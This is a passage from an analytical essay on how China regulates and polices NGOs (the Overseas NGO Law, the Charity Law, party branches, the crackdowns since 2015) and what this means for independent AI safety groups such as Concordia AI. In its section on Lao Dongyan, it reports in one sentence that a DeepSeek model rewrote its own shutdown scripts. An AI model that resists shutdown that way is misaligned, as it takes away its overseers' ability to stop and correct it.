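The law lists fields in which foreign groups may work, including science, education, health, environmental protection and poverty relief, but not human rights or labour. It bans these groups from for-profit and political activities and from harming China's "national and social interests", but it does not define political activity. AI safety research would probably count as science. Advice on how the government should regulate AI companies might count as science or as politics, and the police would decide which.

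A foreign group that wants to work in China has two legal routes. One is to open a representative office, which it can do if it has been active abroad for more than two years and can find an official sponsor, the equivalent of a domestic group's supervisory unit. The police publish a directory of possible sponsors. Once a sponsor agrees, the group has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Each year, the office must submit a plan of its activities and spending, followed by an audited report. It may not recruit members or solicit donations in the mainland.

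The other route is a temporary activity, which lasts up to a year and needs no office. The foreign group must work with a Chinese partner, which files the documents with the police at least 15 days before the activity starts. Only state bodies, official mass organisations, public institutions and registered social organisations can be partners. This excludes companies and informal networks, so the law closed this route to many of the independent groups that had avoided seeking a supervisory unit. If Concordia AI is legally a company, a foreign foundation that wanted to run a temporary project with it would first have to find a university or another qualified partner.

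The law also controls how the money moves. A representative office must use the bank account it has reported to the police. Money for a temporary activity must go through the account of the Chinese partner, which must keep separate books for it. A foreign group that has neither registered an office nor filed a temporary activity may not pay anyone in the mainland to act on its behalf, and nobody there may accept such payment.

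Police can question staff, enter offices, copy documents, close premises, inspect bank accounts and ask a court to freeze them. For lesser breaches, such as a missing annual plan or work outside the registered field, they can issue a warning, stop the activity and confiscate unlawful income. Working without registration can lead to up to ten days' detention for the people directly responsible and a five-year ban for the organisation. A Chinese partner who knowingly takes money from an unregistered group faces the same detention. In the most serious cases, such as subversion or obtaining state secrets, the ministry can ban a group indefinitely and prosecutors can bring charges.

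Article 53 contains an exemption that matters a great deal for AI safety. Foreign schools, hospitals and research bodies in natural science and engineering can conduct academic exchange with Chinese counterparts outside the registration system, under other state rules. A university laboratory in California could therefore study deceptive models with Tsinghua without opening an office or filing a temporary activity. A Californian think tank that paid an analyst in Beijing to write about AI regulation would not be exempt.

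### The case for the law and against it

Chinese officials said that foreign groups had worked for decades without a law that covered most of them, and that a clear legal status would protect the honest ones. The law's first article lists protecting foreign groups' "legitimate rights and interests" among its aims. Officials also said that a few groups had endangered national security. China's leaders partly blamed Western-funded organisations for the protests that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. Fu Ying, who later became the most prominent champion of CnAISDA, was then the legislature's spokesperson and publicly defended the law.

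In May 2016 three United Nations human rights experts called on China to repeal the Overseas NGO Law because they feared police would use its vague bans against critics. Dui Hua writes that the law has sharply limited foreign groups' ability to support Chinese ones. Dui Hua quotes an American environmental group that decided to "stop all activities" in China to avoid putting itself and its partners at risk.

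The government's argument about legal status is reasonable, but it depends on groups being able to get that status. A foreign group can't open an office unless an agency sponsors it, however honest the group is. Morgan Lewis, an American law firm that advises foreign non-profits on how to comply, reports in *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) that groups still struggle to find a sponsor nine years after the law took effect. The law is unclear about what a sponsor must do and how quickly, and agencies worry about being held liable for a foreign organisation. Friends of Nature met the same reluctance in 1993.

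### How many foreign groups stayed

Most published figures count representative offices. Dui Hua took the first two figures in the table from ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society in New York. The third comes from Jessica Batke, a ChinaFile editor, and the last from Morgan Lewis.

| Year | New representative offices |
|---|---:|
| 2017 | 303 |
| 2018 | 133 |
| 2020 | 50 (those still registered in June 2022) |
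| 2025 | 62 |

The fall from 303 approvals in 2017 to 133 in 2018 is partly due to a backlog in the 2017 figure. According to ChinaFile's *Approved Foreign NGO Representative Offices*, every foreign group with a permanent presence had to register once the law took effect, and the authorities had approved 69 offices by 24 April 2017. Early approvals included the US-China Business Council and World Vision Hong Kong, which had worked in China for decades and were registering offices they already had. Some of the 133 approved in 2018 were probably latecomers from the same backlog.

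The later years are a better guide to how many new groups want to come and can get in. The pandemic closed China's borders for most of 2020, so 50 is unusually low. But the highest figure in five years was only 62, even though Conventus Law had reported a clear recovery in 2024. China had 608 registered offices in June 2022 and 728 in March 2026, a net gain of only about 30 a year.

Fu Ying had put the number of foreign non-profits active in China in 2016 at about 7,000. Her figure probably included groups that came for a single project and never had an office, many of which could now file temporary activities instead of opening one. By the time the number of offices reached 631, the police had recorded 4,018 temporary activities, according to China Development Brief, a Beijing publication about the non-profit sector. The difference between 7,000 and 631 therefore doesn't mean that nine in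 ten groups left, and nobody seems to know how many left altogether.

The figures for environmental groups have the same problem. New environmental offices fell from 36 in 2017 to 13 in 2018, while filings for temporary environmental activities rose from 39 to 71. Dui Hua thinks the filings very likely rose because groups were avoiding the difficulty of opening an office. That is plausible, but some groups may have needed a year to learn the procedure, and one group can file for several activities. ChinaFile also decided which offices and activities were environmental, sometimes counting the same one in several fields, and called this sorting "more art than science". Its environmental series ends in August 2022, when it closed the project.

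The type of foreign NGO in China matters more than the total number, because an accountants' association counts toward the total but does nothing for a river group in Yunnan. According to ChinaFile, trade was the most common field among foreign NGO offices in the first half of 2017, but only two of that period's 130 temporary activities concerned trade. The well-known arrivals of 2024 included two accountancy bodies, ACCA and CPA Australia, and the American Heart Association.

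Foreign money for environmental policy continued where a powerful agency wanted it. Energy Foundation China is the Beijing office of a Californian charity that funds clean energy work, and its sponsor is the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The foundation can pay for research that the commission's staff will read, which is very valuable, but it would be risky for a programme officer to fund a campaign against one of the commission's projects.

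### Shanghai's offer to technology groups

Parts of Shanghai are now trying to attract foreign non-profits. Since January 2025 the Pudong district has helped them look for sponsors and has let groups in the economic and technology fields charge "reasonable fees" for non-profit activities. Since January 2026 the authorities in Lin-gang, a special zone within Pudong, have been able to sponsor technology groups themselves. Morgan Lewis reports that they will also refund half the cost of some activities, up to 2 million yuan for a global event. They also offer help accessing the international internet, which China's censors normally restrict.

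A foreign AI safety organisation might qualify, especially if it wanted to hold a technical workshop around the World AI Conference in July. It would still have to register with the police and avoid political activities. Lin-gang's officials presumably want foreign laboratories and conferences that will help local industry. An organisation that tests models for security flaws would therefore have a better chance than one that wants companies to train fewer models.

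### Chinese foundations, companies and state contracts

As foreign grants became harder to obtain, environmental groups turned to Chinese business. About 80 entrepreneurs founded the Society of Entrepreneurs and Ecology (SEE) in 2004 in Alxa, a desert region of Inner Mongolia that was a source of Beijing's sandstorms. SEE set up a foundation four years later. It is best known for planting desert shrubs, but it has also given start-up grants to small environmental groups and paid others to watch local polluters. Most other Chinese foundations run their own projects and give little to independent organisations.

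Alibaba, the e-commerce company, promised in 2010 to set aside 0.3 per cent of its yearly revenue for environmental and other good causes, and opened a foundation the following year. Much of the foundation's environmental money has gone to protecting water. It also helped Friends of Nature start a fund for environmental lawsuits in 2015, so a company foundation will sometimes support confrontation when the law has recently allowed it and the defendants are other companies.

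Company foundations that pay for criticism of their own industry are much harder to find. SEE's members include property developers and manufacturers, who have good reason to prefer funding tree planting to funding an investigation of a fellow member. Alibaba would be an awkward source of money for a group that ranks Alibaba's AI models. Business donors can also get into trouble with the authorities. Ren Zhiqiang, a property developer who once led SEE, called for more press freedom and in 2020 wrote an essay that mocked Xi Jinping. That September, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption.

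Ordinary company donations tend to go to schools, hospitals and disaster relief, where the results are easy to photograph. Few executives want to explain to the local government why they funded a group that sued it. Even well-disposed donors prefer to fund projects rather than salaries. The Charity Law reinforces this preference by generally capping management costs at 10 per cent of yearly spending for foundations that raise money from the public. A research group spends most of its money on people, so it has to persuade donors that funding its project means paying its researchers.

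The state is the other large buyer of NGO services. In 2012 the central government began setting aside about 200 million yuan a year for services by social organisations, and local governments have bought far more. Government contracts pay for services such as elderly care, recycling lessons and HIV tests. A city might hire an environmental group to inspect its rivers, but it will not usually fund a lawsuit against its own water bureau or research into the causes of the bureau's failures.

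These sources replaced some of the foreign money, but they pay for only part of the work it supported. A group can find a Chinese donor for tree planting, nature education or pollution monitoring. It will have more trouble funding litigation against state companies, help for people in disputes with officials, and general running costs, which foreign foundations used to cover.

### The cuts in Washington

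American government funding has since shrunk too, this time because of decisions in Washington. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and in July it closed the US Agency for International Development. According to ChinaFile's *How to Be Chinese and Progressive in 2026* (2026), the cuts severely weakened reporting on Chinese political prisoners, networks that help refugees, and labour rights work abroad. Yaqiu Wang, a former researcher at Human Rights Watch and Freedom House, argued that China's human rights movement urgently needed other funders.

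Environmental groups inside China probably lost much less, because they had relied more on private foundations and the 2017 law had already made it hard for them to accept grants from American agencies. The cuts mainly hurt organisations outside the mainland, including some that Chinese activists had moved abroad to start. Still, a donor's own government can cut off funding to an AI safety group in China as suddenly as Beijing can, and the group has no say in either decision.

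### Why independent AI safety researchers have so little money

Private foundations in the United States and Britain fund much of the world's non-profit AI safety research. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In May 2026 it was looking for grantmakers with a background in China, according to a notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. These grantmakers might fund research about China in Washington or London rather than make grants in Beijing. To pay independent researchers in mainland China, the foundation would need either an office with an official sponsor or a qualified partner for each project.

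Nick Corvino's ChinaTalk essay of 5 October 2026 describes what this leaves for people in China who want to work on AI safety outside an institution. Corvino is a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and has a master's degree from Peking University, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Nick Corvino*. EconoTimes reports that he points to a shortage of money and full-time posts, and to a funding system and non-profit rules that favour people inside established institutions. Firms that sell safety services depend on customers willing to pay. Corvino dates the growth of modern Chinese charity to the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, so donors have had less than two decades to become interested in unusual causes.

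*Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan, estimates that Chinese donors gave 151 billion yuan in 2023. That was about 0.12 per cent of the country's economic output, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States, although the American figure includes donations to churches. Individuals supplied only 22 per cent of the Chinese total. In the United States they give most of the money, and a few very rich donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety.

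But Chinese philanthropy is large enough to support a field this small. One thousandth of the 14.6 billion yuan donated to scientific research in 2023 would pay about 35 researchers 400,000 yuan each for a year, which could easily double the number of independent AI safety researchers in China. In 2022, Tencent alone promised 10 billion yuan over ten years for basic science. Its New Cornerstone programme gives established scientists several million yuan a year to follow their own ideas, but only if they hold full-time posts at a university or research institute.

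Money is available, and donors send it to institutions, partly for legal reasons. A university already has official status, can accept large donations and can take responsibility for the researcher if something goes wrong. A new non-profit must first register, and needs a separate qualification before it can raise money from the public. Since a 2023 amendment, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the party's leadership. Donors who take that clause seriously will see little advantage in supporting someone no institution is willing to employ.

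How much this holds back safety research depends on the type of research. Chinese output of frontier safety papers has grown quickly with hardly any money for independent research, so universities seem able to support technical work. They are less suitable for a researcher who wants to publish a damaging comparison of Chinese companies, because some of those companies fund university laboratories and hire their graduates. Independent money would add most to this kind of work. A donor could therefore do more good by funding three secure posts for model evaluators than by funding another thirty papers on how to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

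Such a donor is most likely to be an entrepreneur who made money outside AI. SEE started in roughly this way, with business people who funded work on a problem that was not their industry's main concern. No AI equivalent of SEE has appeared yet.

### Concordia AI's income

Concordia AI has published far more about its work than about its funding. The best-documented payment is DeepSeek's fixed fee for the test published in November 2026. Concordia's other activities suggest possible sources of income, such as advice to companies, research contracts and conference sponsors, but they don't show how much each contributes or whether foreign foundations contribute anything.

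The Overseas NGO Law regulates non-profits, so a foreign company may buy a safety test from a firm in Beijing without registering with the police, but a foreign foundation that gave the firm a grant for the same test could break the law. Concordia AI's Singapore office might accept foreign grants for work in Singapore, but if it passed the money to Beijing on a foreign non-profit's behalf, the police could treat this as covert funding.

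Secrecy about income does little to protect a group with critics in two countries, though it is understandable. Anyone who already suspects Concordia AI of serving Beijing or Washington will assume the worst about any gap in its accounts. Publishing a list of funders, with the share of its income each one provides, would at least limit the argument to real donors. Environmental groups that had taken Ford Foundation money openly could point out that Chinese ministries and universities had taken it too.

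### From Beijing to San Francisco

Concordia AI needs foreign contacts for its work even when no money changes hands. In October 2026, it explained China's new export controls on AI to foreign readers in its newsletter. Its staff also visited the United States that autumn, and Politico reported on the trip on 18 November (summarised in Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*).

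The delegation briefed OpenAI employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety at the company's San Francisco headquarters. It met technology companies in New York and Washington, took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly, and appeared at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of coordinating an international slowdown. According to Ng, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

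American researchers have few people to ask besides Concordia AI. Chinese officials are unlikely to speculate about a slowdown while meeting with OpenAI, and a Chinese competitor's answer would be hard to trust. Concordia knows the companies and the standards committees well enough to correct basic mistakes, such as which Chinese rules already mention loss of control. But it can't promise anything for the government, and it would be a mistake for an American to take Ng's or Tse's view as an official signal.

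The visit came at a bad time in both countries. In China, the foreign ministry had attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown only weeks earlier. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that before that, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. A hostile commentator in Beijing could say that a Chinese organisation had met American companies to discuss slowing Chinese AI, which would benefit those companies.

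In the United States, Maxwell's article appeared two days after a report that Washington and nine allies had signed a declaration meant to secure AI supply chains against China. The Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened an investigation into such use. None of this was aimed at Concordia AI, but a congressional investigator who learned that a Beijing group had briefed OpenAI's engineers would certainly want to know who had paid for the flights. Even the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had interviewed Tse at length and come away impressed, told listeners that he could not rule out "a hidden agenda on the Chinese side".

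Meetings between prominent scientists carry less risk for participants. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together five times since October 2023, in Beijing, Shanghai, Venice and London, and at Ditchley Park in England. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes their purpose as joint technical assessments. The scientists publish what they agree on, so both governments can read it. A participant like Andrew Yao also has the support of Tsinghua University and a letter from Xi Jinping.

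Concordia AI's staff lack that protection, so it would be sensible for them to say the same things in both countries and to publish their briefings afterwards. It is hard to present a slide shown at OpenAI as a secret if it has already appeared in Chinese on the group's website. Being this open would rule out some frank conversations, perhaps including the ones about a slowdown that the Americans most wanted to have.

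## Party control and policing since 2015

A group in Beijing may reassure critics abroad by publishing its briefings, but it also has to satisfy the Chinese authorities. A wave of arrests in 2015 put pressure on Chinese groups, and the party has since established a presence inside many of the organisations it tolerates. In 2017, the Overseas NGO Law put the police in charge of foreign non-profits.

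### The arrests of 2015

On the eve of International Women's Day in March 2015, police detained Zheng Churan, Wei Tingting, Wang Man, Wu Rongrong and Li Tingting, five feminists who planned to protest against sexual harassment on public transport. Dui Hua cites the case as an example of how the authorities use Article 293 of the Criminal Law, the "picking quarrels" offence, against activists. A court had already used the same article against Zhao Lianhai, the organiser of the milk parents. Police released the women on bail in April, after raiding Yirenping, which had campaigned for them.

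On 9 July 2015 police began rounding up human rights lawyers. They targeted more than 300 lawyers and activists, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). Human Rights Watch's *China Prominent Rights Lawyer Sentenced to 5 Years* (2026) reports that one of them, Xie Yang from Changsha, was tortured, convicted of "inciting subversion" and imprisoned until 2017. Police detained him again in January 2022. He had been campaigning for a young teacher whom the authorities had sent to a psychiatric facility. In March 2026 he was sentenced to five years in prison.

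In December 2015, police arrested at least 25 people from five connected labour groups in Guangdong, according to *Xi Jinping-Style Control and Civil Society Responses* (Fu and Dirks, 2021). Labour groups had long stayed out of trouble by coaching workers to complain as individuals. These five, which had funding from Hong Kong, went further and coached factory workers to strike.

Environmental groups were not the main targets in 2015, but their directors could see that the police now objected to street protests, strikes and money from outside the mainland.

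### Party branches inside NGOs

The groups that stayed open had to accept a party presence. As late as 2016, a social organisation with three or more party members could choose whether to form a branch, the party's basic unit, but Fu and Dirks write that rules issued in 2018 made it compulsory. Central guidelines from August 2016 had already demanded "effective cover" in all NGOs, Taipei Times (2016) reported. In 2023 the party announced a Central Social Affairs Department to supervise this work.

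A party branch organises political study and reports to a higher party body, and officials increasingly expect it to help run the group too. Shanghai's 2026 civil affairs plan calls for a better mechanism for party organisations to take part in major decisions. Shenzhen's 2026 audit checklist requires auditors to read a group's decision records for signs that its party organisation has not played its proper role. Under inspection rules in force since January 2026, membership associations must report every year on their party organisation and its activities.

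Trade associations have even less room to act independently. A joint party and government opinion published in April 2026 makes whoever manages an industry responsible for its party work as well. If the industry ministry sponsored an association of AI companies, the ministry's own party organisation would lead the association's party organisation.

In June 2026 the members of Beijing You'an Aixin Jiayuan, a group that works on HIV and chronic liver disease, approved a draft charter. Its second article commits the group to the party's overall leadership and to setting up a party organisation. The fifth article sets out the group's purpose, which includes reducing discrimination against people with infectious diseases. Yirenping had much the same aim, but You'an's supervisory unit is the city health commission, and its listed activities are education, research, training and advice, with no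 mention of lawsuits.

There is little evidence on how often a party branch has overruled a group's director. In a small group where the director is also the branch secretary, the branch may add only some study sessions and an extra page in the annual report. It matters more in a dispute, because someone inside the group must answer to the higher party body. The existence of a branch therefore doesn't prove that the party directs an AI safety group's research. A foreign partner would learn more by asking whether the branch reviews publications or hiring.

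Shenzhen's auditors also check whether serving or retired officials hold posts in breach of the rules. If these checks become stricter, independent groups could lose the retired officials on their boards.

### What the Charity Law changed

Reformers hoped that the Charity Law of 2016 would let grassroots groups register without a supervisory unit. Fu and Dirks write that it did. Snape (2021), in *Cultivate Aridity and Deprive them of Air*, disagrees, because the law left room for further conditions and officials still decide case by case whether to allow direct registration, with some rejecting applications just to be safe.

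Later events support Snape. In 2018 the civil affairs ministry published a draft regulation that would have let four kinds of group register directly, including science and technology groups. ICNL reports that the ministry has left the draft off its yearly legislative agenda since 2024, most recently in June 2026. A revised regulation took effect in March 2026, but Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) describes changes that mostly concern mergers, debts and deregistration. AI safety institutes therefore still have no easier way to register.

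The Charity Law did help some groups that were already registered. Under the 2016 text, those with official charitable status could apply to raise money from the public after two years, and the 2023 amendment cut the wait to one year. However, only about 13,600 organisations, 1.5 per cent of the total, had that status at the end of 2023.

The 2016 Charity Law did not mention the party. The amended Article 4, in force since September 2024, puts charity work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China", in the translation China Daily published as *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The law still lists pollution control as a charitable activity, so environmental groups kept their legal basis. The sentence on party leadership mainly gives a cautious official another reason to refuse an application. Another amendment requires charities to follow approval or filing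 procedures when they accept foreign donations.

### The campaigns against "illegal social organisations"

The civil affairs ministry has grown less tolerant of unregistered groups and ran national campaigns against them in 2018, 2021 and 2023. Snape argues that the 2021 campaign changed the method. Earlier campaigns had pursued organisations one at a time, usually for fraud. In March 2021, a joint notice from 22 party and state bodies aimed to cut off everything an unregistered group needs.

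The notice contains six prohibitions. Companies, public institutions and registered NGOs must not work with an unregistered group, lend it a bank account or accept it as a branch. Party officials must not take part in its activities, and journalists must not report on them. Venues, internet companies and banks must not serve unregistered groups. A new group would now find it much harder to start as a branch of another institution, as Friends of Nature did.

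The notice also weakened the arrangement Spires found in Guangdong, where officials tolerated useful groups that had no legal status. Local leaders' promotions now depend partly on how well they enforce the law, so ignoring an illegal group has become riskier for them.

New measures for banning unregistered groups took effect on 1 May 2025, according to 新华社 (2025), the Chinese service of Xinhua. They cover anyone who operates as an association, foundation or social service organisation without registering, or who continues after losing registration. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that small neighbourhood groups under local government management are exempt, and that officials may spare a minor offender that dissolves itself. The relevant authorities can also act against people who help a banned group.

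The published totals count different things. Fu and Dirks took the first two from a government database. *Civil Society* (2024), a report by the CECC, a US congressional commission, cites official media for the third. CCTV reported the last.

| Period | What officials counted | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| December 2015 to June 2021 | Registered groups suspended or struck off | 5,579 |
| Up to June 2021 | Groups banned | 294 |
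| 2023 | Unregistered groups "censured" | 1,100 |
| 2024 | Unregistered groups "dealt with" | 1,066 |

China had about 879,000 registered social organisations at the end of 2024, so the authorities suspended or struck off fewer than one in a hundred over five and a half years. A conservative estimate from 2006 put the number of unregistered groups at 2 million or more. If there were still that many in 2024, the authorities acted against about one in 2,000 of them that year.

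Many of the targets were not activists. *China cracks down on illegal social organizations, tightens oversight* (Cheng, 2024) reports that some had falsely claimed "state-level" status to deceive the public. In the first nine months of 2024, the ministry disbanded 152 groups, persuaded 383 to close and told 124 to register. These totals leave out any group that gave up quietly because it could no longer book a room or open an account, which is how the 2021 notice was meant to work.

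An AI safety reading group that calls itself an association, rents a hall and advertises online could violate these rules. The same group inside a university would probably be safe. The 2025 measures appear not to cover a company that operates openly as a company, which would help Concordia AI if it is legally a company.

### Landlords, ratings and secrets

Some pressure on NGOs never appears in official figures. ICNL lists tax investigations, interference in banking and harassment through a group's landlord or utility company. A group that loses its lease can rarely prove that the police called the landlord. Police used this tactic in some places before 2015, and in 2013 they forced a Green Watershed workshop out of a coffee shop. The 2021 notice extended the tactic across the country. According to Snape, the ministry called in the operators of well-known Beijing venues, internet companies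 and business associations to explain what it expected of them.

Registered national organisations that "collude" with an unregistered group risk losing their tax benefits and their official rating. Ratings became more useful in March 2026, when new assessment rules encouraged groups rated 3A or above to take government contracts and allowed simpler annual inspections for those rated 4A or above. A foundation that wants to keep these benefits might therefore refuse to fund an informal group even if no official asks it to.

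Security laws add a different kind of uncertainty. The National Security Law of July 2015 defines security broadly enough to include the political system and the economy. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to unclassified documents and data that bear on national security. A 2024 revision extended the State Secrets Law to "work secrets", which are not state secrets but which officials consider harmful to release. A revised Cybersecurity Law with higher penalties took effect in January 2026 (Yaqiu Wang, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, 2026).

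State security officers detained Liu Shu in 2016, so environmental groups had reason to worry about such laws even before the revisions. AI evaluators could have similar trouble if they test whether a model can attack Chinese power stations. The government would find the results useful but might not want anyone else to have them.

### Green Leaf Action

Xue Renyi, a former businessman, started Green Leaf Action in the south-western city of Chongqing in early 2016. Dui Hua describes it as an environmental group that promoted safe food, clean air and clean water. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Pan Bin 潘斌* (2020) adds that the group sought to abolish the existing medical insurance and social security systems and to end collusion between government and business.

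Pan Bin, a demobilised soldier and one of its active members, had earlier spent a year in a labour camp for writing online in 2011 about creating his own party. Police detained him in June 2017 and reportedly kept him in a psychiatric hospital for at least six months, though he had no history of mental illness. The authorities accused him of helping to organise petitioners who wanted to take their grievances to officials. In December 2018 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for picking quarrels. His lawyer said one of those years was for refusing to admit guilt.

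Xue was himself briefly in custody in June 2017, after visiting Pan. Police also warned him that foreign forces "controlled" and "manipulated" his group. Dui Hua dates the warning to December 2016, while Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Xue Renyi 薛仁义* (2021) places it shortly before his arrest.

That arrest came on 1 May 2018, after online appeals had urged people across China to rally for their rights that day. Police seized Xue in a Chongqing square, where he was taking photographs with green leaves in his shirt pocket. They soon released others seized that day, but the county detention centre denied for more than eight months that it was holding him. When his girlfriend, Zhao Anxiu, tried to find him, police interrogated her for over 20 hours. She said they shackled her legs and slapped her. Xue served three years, also for picking quarrels, and left detention on 30 April 2021.

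This is weak evidence that asking for clean water is enough to lead to prison. Pan had also tried to found a party and helped petitioners, and Xue went to a public square on a day when police nationwide expected protests. A group that only measured air pollution would have run a smaller risk. The accusation of foreign control is more worrying for other groups, because the police did not have to prove it and Xue had no obvious way to disprove it.

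### A desert volunteer in Ningxia

Li Genshan, a former poacher who led volunteers protecting gazelles in Ningxia, worked much more closely with officials. In 2019 his team received a small reward for helping forestry officers fight poachers. That October, he and two other environmentalists accused a paper manufacturer of having dumped waste in the Tengger Desert. The central government investigated and punished 11 people, including two local officials.

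Local police detained Li in September 2020. Sixth Tone's *Environmental Activist Sentenced to 54 Months in Prison* reports that the authorities dropped charges of extortion and robbery for lack of evidence. They then prosecuted him for picking quarrels and for involvement in the deaths of two protected gazelles. A car he was riding in had hit one, and an acquaintance's dog had caught the other. Li denied the charges, but in August 2021 a court sentenced him to 54 months. Two of his team members also went to prison.

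The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Li had followed the cooperative approach by giving Beijing evidence of a local failure, and Beijing had acted on it. But the central government did not protect him from the police in Ningxia. In the same year, courts in Yunnan ruled for Friends of Nature against a state-owned dam builder. Friends of Nature had a Beijing registration, lawyers and a national reputation, while Li had few such advantages.

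### What researchers have found

Research broadly supports the view that environmental groups became more careful. In its review of earlier work, *Morally-Grounded Activism in Urban China* (Lora-Wainwright, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some groups had moved closer to residents' concerns shortly before 2013 but have since kept their distance. Officials have become less tolerant of confrontation and of independently published pollution data. The state increasingly runs the projects in which citizens collect data.

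Some activists have turned from policy to everyday life. Lora-Wainwright and colleagues spent nine months studying a shop and community centre in an east-coast city that promotes reuse and low-waste living. Other scholars have explained such projects as a way to avoid political trouble, but the people at the shop also talked about ethics and care for others. A researcher who treated every change of topic as self-censorship would therefore overstate the effect of repression.

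Collins (2022), in *Internet Mediated NGO Activity*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from environmental groups' posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. The groups worked under severe constraints and avoided open confrontation, but they kept some autonomy. However, this evidence comes only from groups that survived.

None of these findings is a proper before-and-after comparison, which would require following the same groups from before 2015, including those that closed. The best records cover arrests. ICNL's description of a "climate of self-censorship" is believable, but nobody knows how many reports self-censorship has prevented.

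### Shrinking for everyone, or sorting?

The past decade can be read as the state steadily restricting every independent group, or as the state treating different kinds of groups differently. In line with the first reading, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) says a multiyear crackdown has "devastated" civil society. In line with the second, ICNL describes a "dual-track strategy" of reforms for charities, service providers and professional associations and repression for critical or independent groups. Fu and Dirks similarly distinguish "obedient" from "disobedient" groups, but add that the party has tied both kinds more closely to itself.

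The number of registered organisations has fallen only slightly from its peak, which fits sorting better. The AIDS groups fit too, because the state funded more of them each year while police were arresting labour organisers. But an organisation's survival is a poor measure of how freely it can work, since an environmental group that stops testing soil and starts teaching children to recycle is still included in the count.

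A better test would be whether technical and service groups still publish their own measurements, name the companies or agencies at fault, take them to court and get answers from ministries. If the state is only separating groups it tolerates from those it doesn't, these groups should do all this about as often as they did in 2013. If it is restricting all groups, they will have survived but will name fewer offenders. Comparing cities could also help, since some enforced the 2021 notice more strictly than others.

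The evidence suggests that the authorities select which groups survive and also restrict what those groups can do. IPE kept its pollution map and gained the environment ministry's permission for it. Yet officials have kept refusing data to Green Taihang and Friends of Nature, and the new environmental code has narrowed the range of lawsuits NGOs can bring. The evidence is limited to a few prominent groups, so the conclusion is tentative.

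For now, AI safety is among the fields the authorities favour. Shanghai's plan for social organisations, *2025年上海市社会组织工作要点* (2025), promises to support science and technology groups in research, academic exchange and training. It also tells all groups to listen to the party and follow it.

### Lao Dongyan and the limits of AI criticism

Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. She later warned that a proposed national cyber ID, a government system through which people could verify their identity online, would greatly expand the state's control over citizens. Yaqiu Wang writes in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026) that the authorities quickly deleted Lao's posts and suspended her social media account. State media also attacked her. The rules for the ID took effect in July 2025.

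Lao held a post at the same university as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Yao has signed a public statement about AI-driven cyberattacks, Shanghai AI Lab has published a framework for when developers should suspend a model, and Concordia AI has reported that a DeepSeek model rewrote its own shutdown scripts. These public documents are arguably more alarming than Lao's complaint about subway cameras.

The difference seems to be whom the criticism blames. Safety researchers find faults in companies' products and offer the government a way to manage them, while Lao objected to the government's own use of technology. Wang notes that people can discuss job losses and scams caused by AI, especially if they present the subject as responsible governance. Yet censors have removed articles that asked the government to allow foreign AI tools, and others that warned of AI lowering the quality of creative work.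 Criticism of a product can therefore be censored if it casts doubt on national policy.

One professor's case isn't enough to establish exactly where the limit lies. A technical group would test it harder by measuring how often police facial recognition misidentifies people, or how political censorship affects a model's honesty. Both are reasonable subjects for a safety evaluation. A group could study the second by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but publishing the results in Chinese would be much riskier than publishing a model's score on a biological weapons evaluation.

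### No known punishment of an AI safety group

No AI safety group in mainland China is publicly known to have been raided, fined or forced to close. Wang looks for repression and finds a good deal of it, but does not name a case of this kind. The lack of known cases, together with years of open publishing and appearances at the World AI Conference, is fair evidence against a general ban on the subject.

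The absence of raids so far is weak evidence that any particular AI safety group is safe. Very few independent groups exist, and Concordia AI, the best known, is only about six years old. Even with a 10% risk of a raid each year, it would have had about a 53% chance of avoiding one for six years. Yirenping had operated for almost nine years when police raided it.

Milder pressure would probably not become public. An official might advise a group to drop a report, a venue might cancel a booking, or a ministry might stop sending invitations. The group would have good reason to keep quiet, because it could lose its remaining access if it complained. Foreign funders and partners would learn more from asking a group privately which projects it has abandoned, and why, than from the absence of bad news.

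## How far the comparison with AI holds

Chinese officials think about AI differently from pollution, so AI safety groups may fare better or worse than environmental groups did. AI matters more to the state's plans, and its worst dangers are harder to see. But China's leaders began to talk about AI risk before AI had caused anything like a smog crisis. Their interest may not help independent groups, because the state can give all the work on AI risk to its own laboratories.

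### A strategic industry

In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang explains that once Beijing calls a technology strategic, ministries, local governments, banks and companies all promote it. Opponents of the Nu River dams found an agency that disagreed with the planners, but people who want slower AI development would have more trouble finding one. DeepSeek began as a private company, but Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that it is now partly state-owned, so a group that criticises its models may be criticising a state investment.

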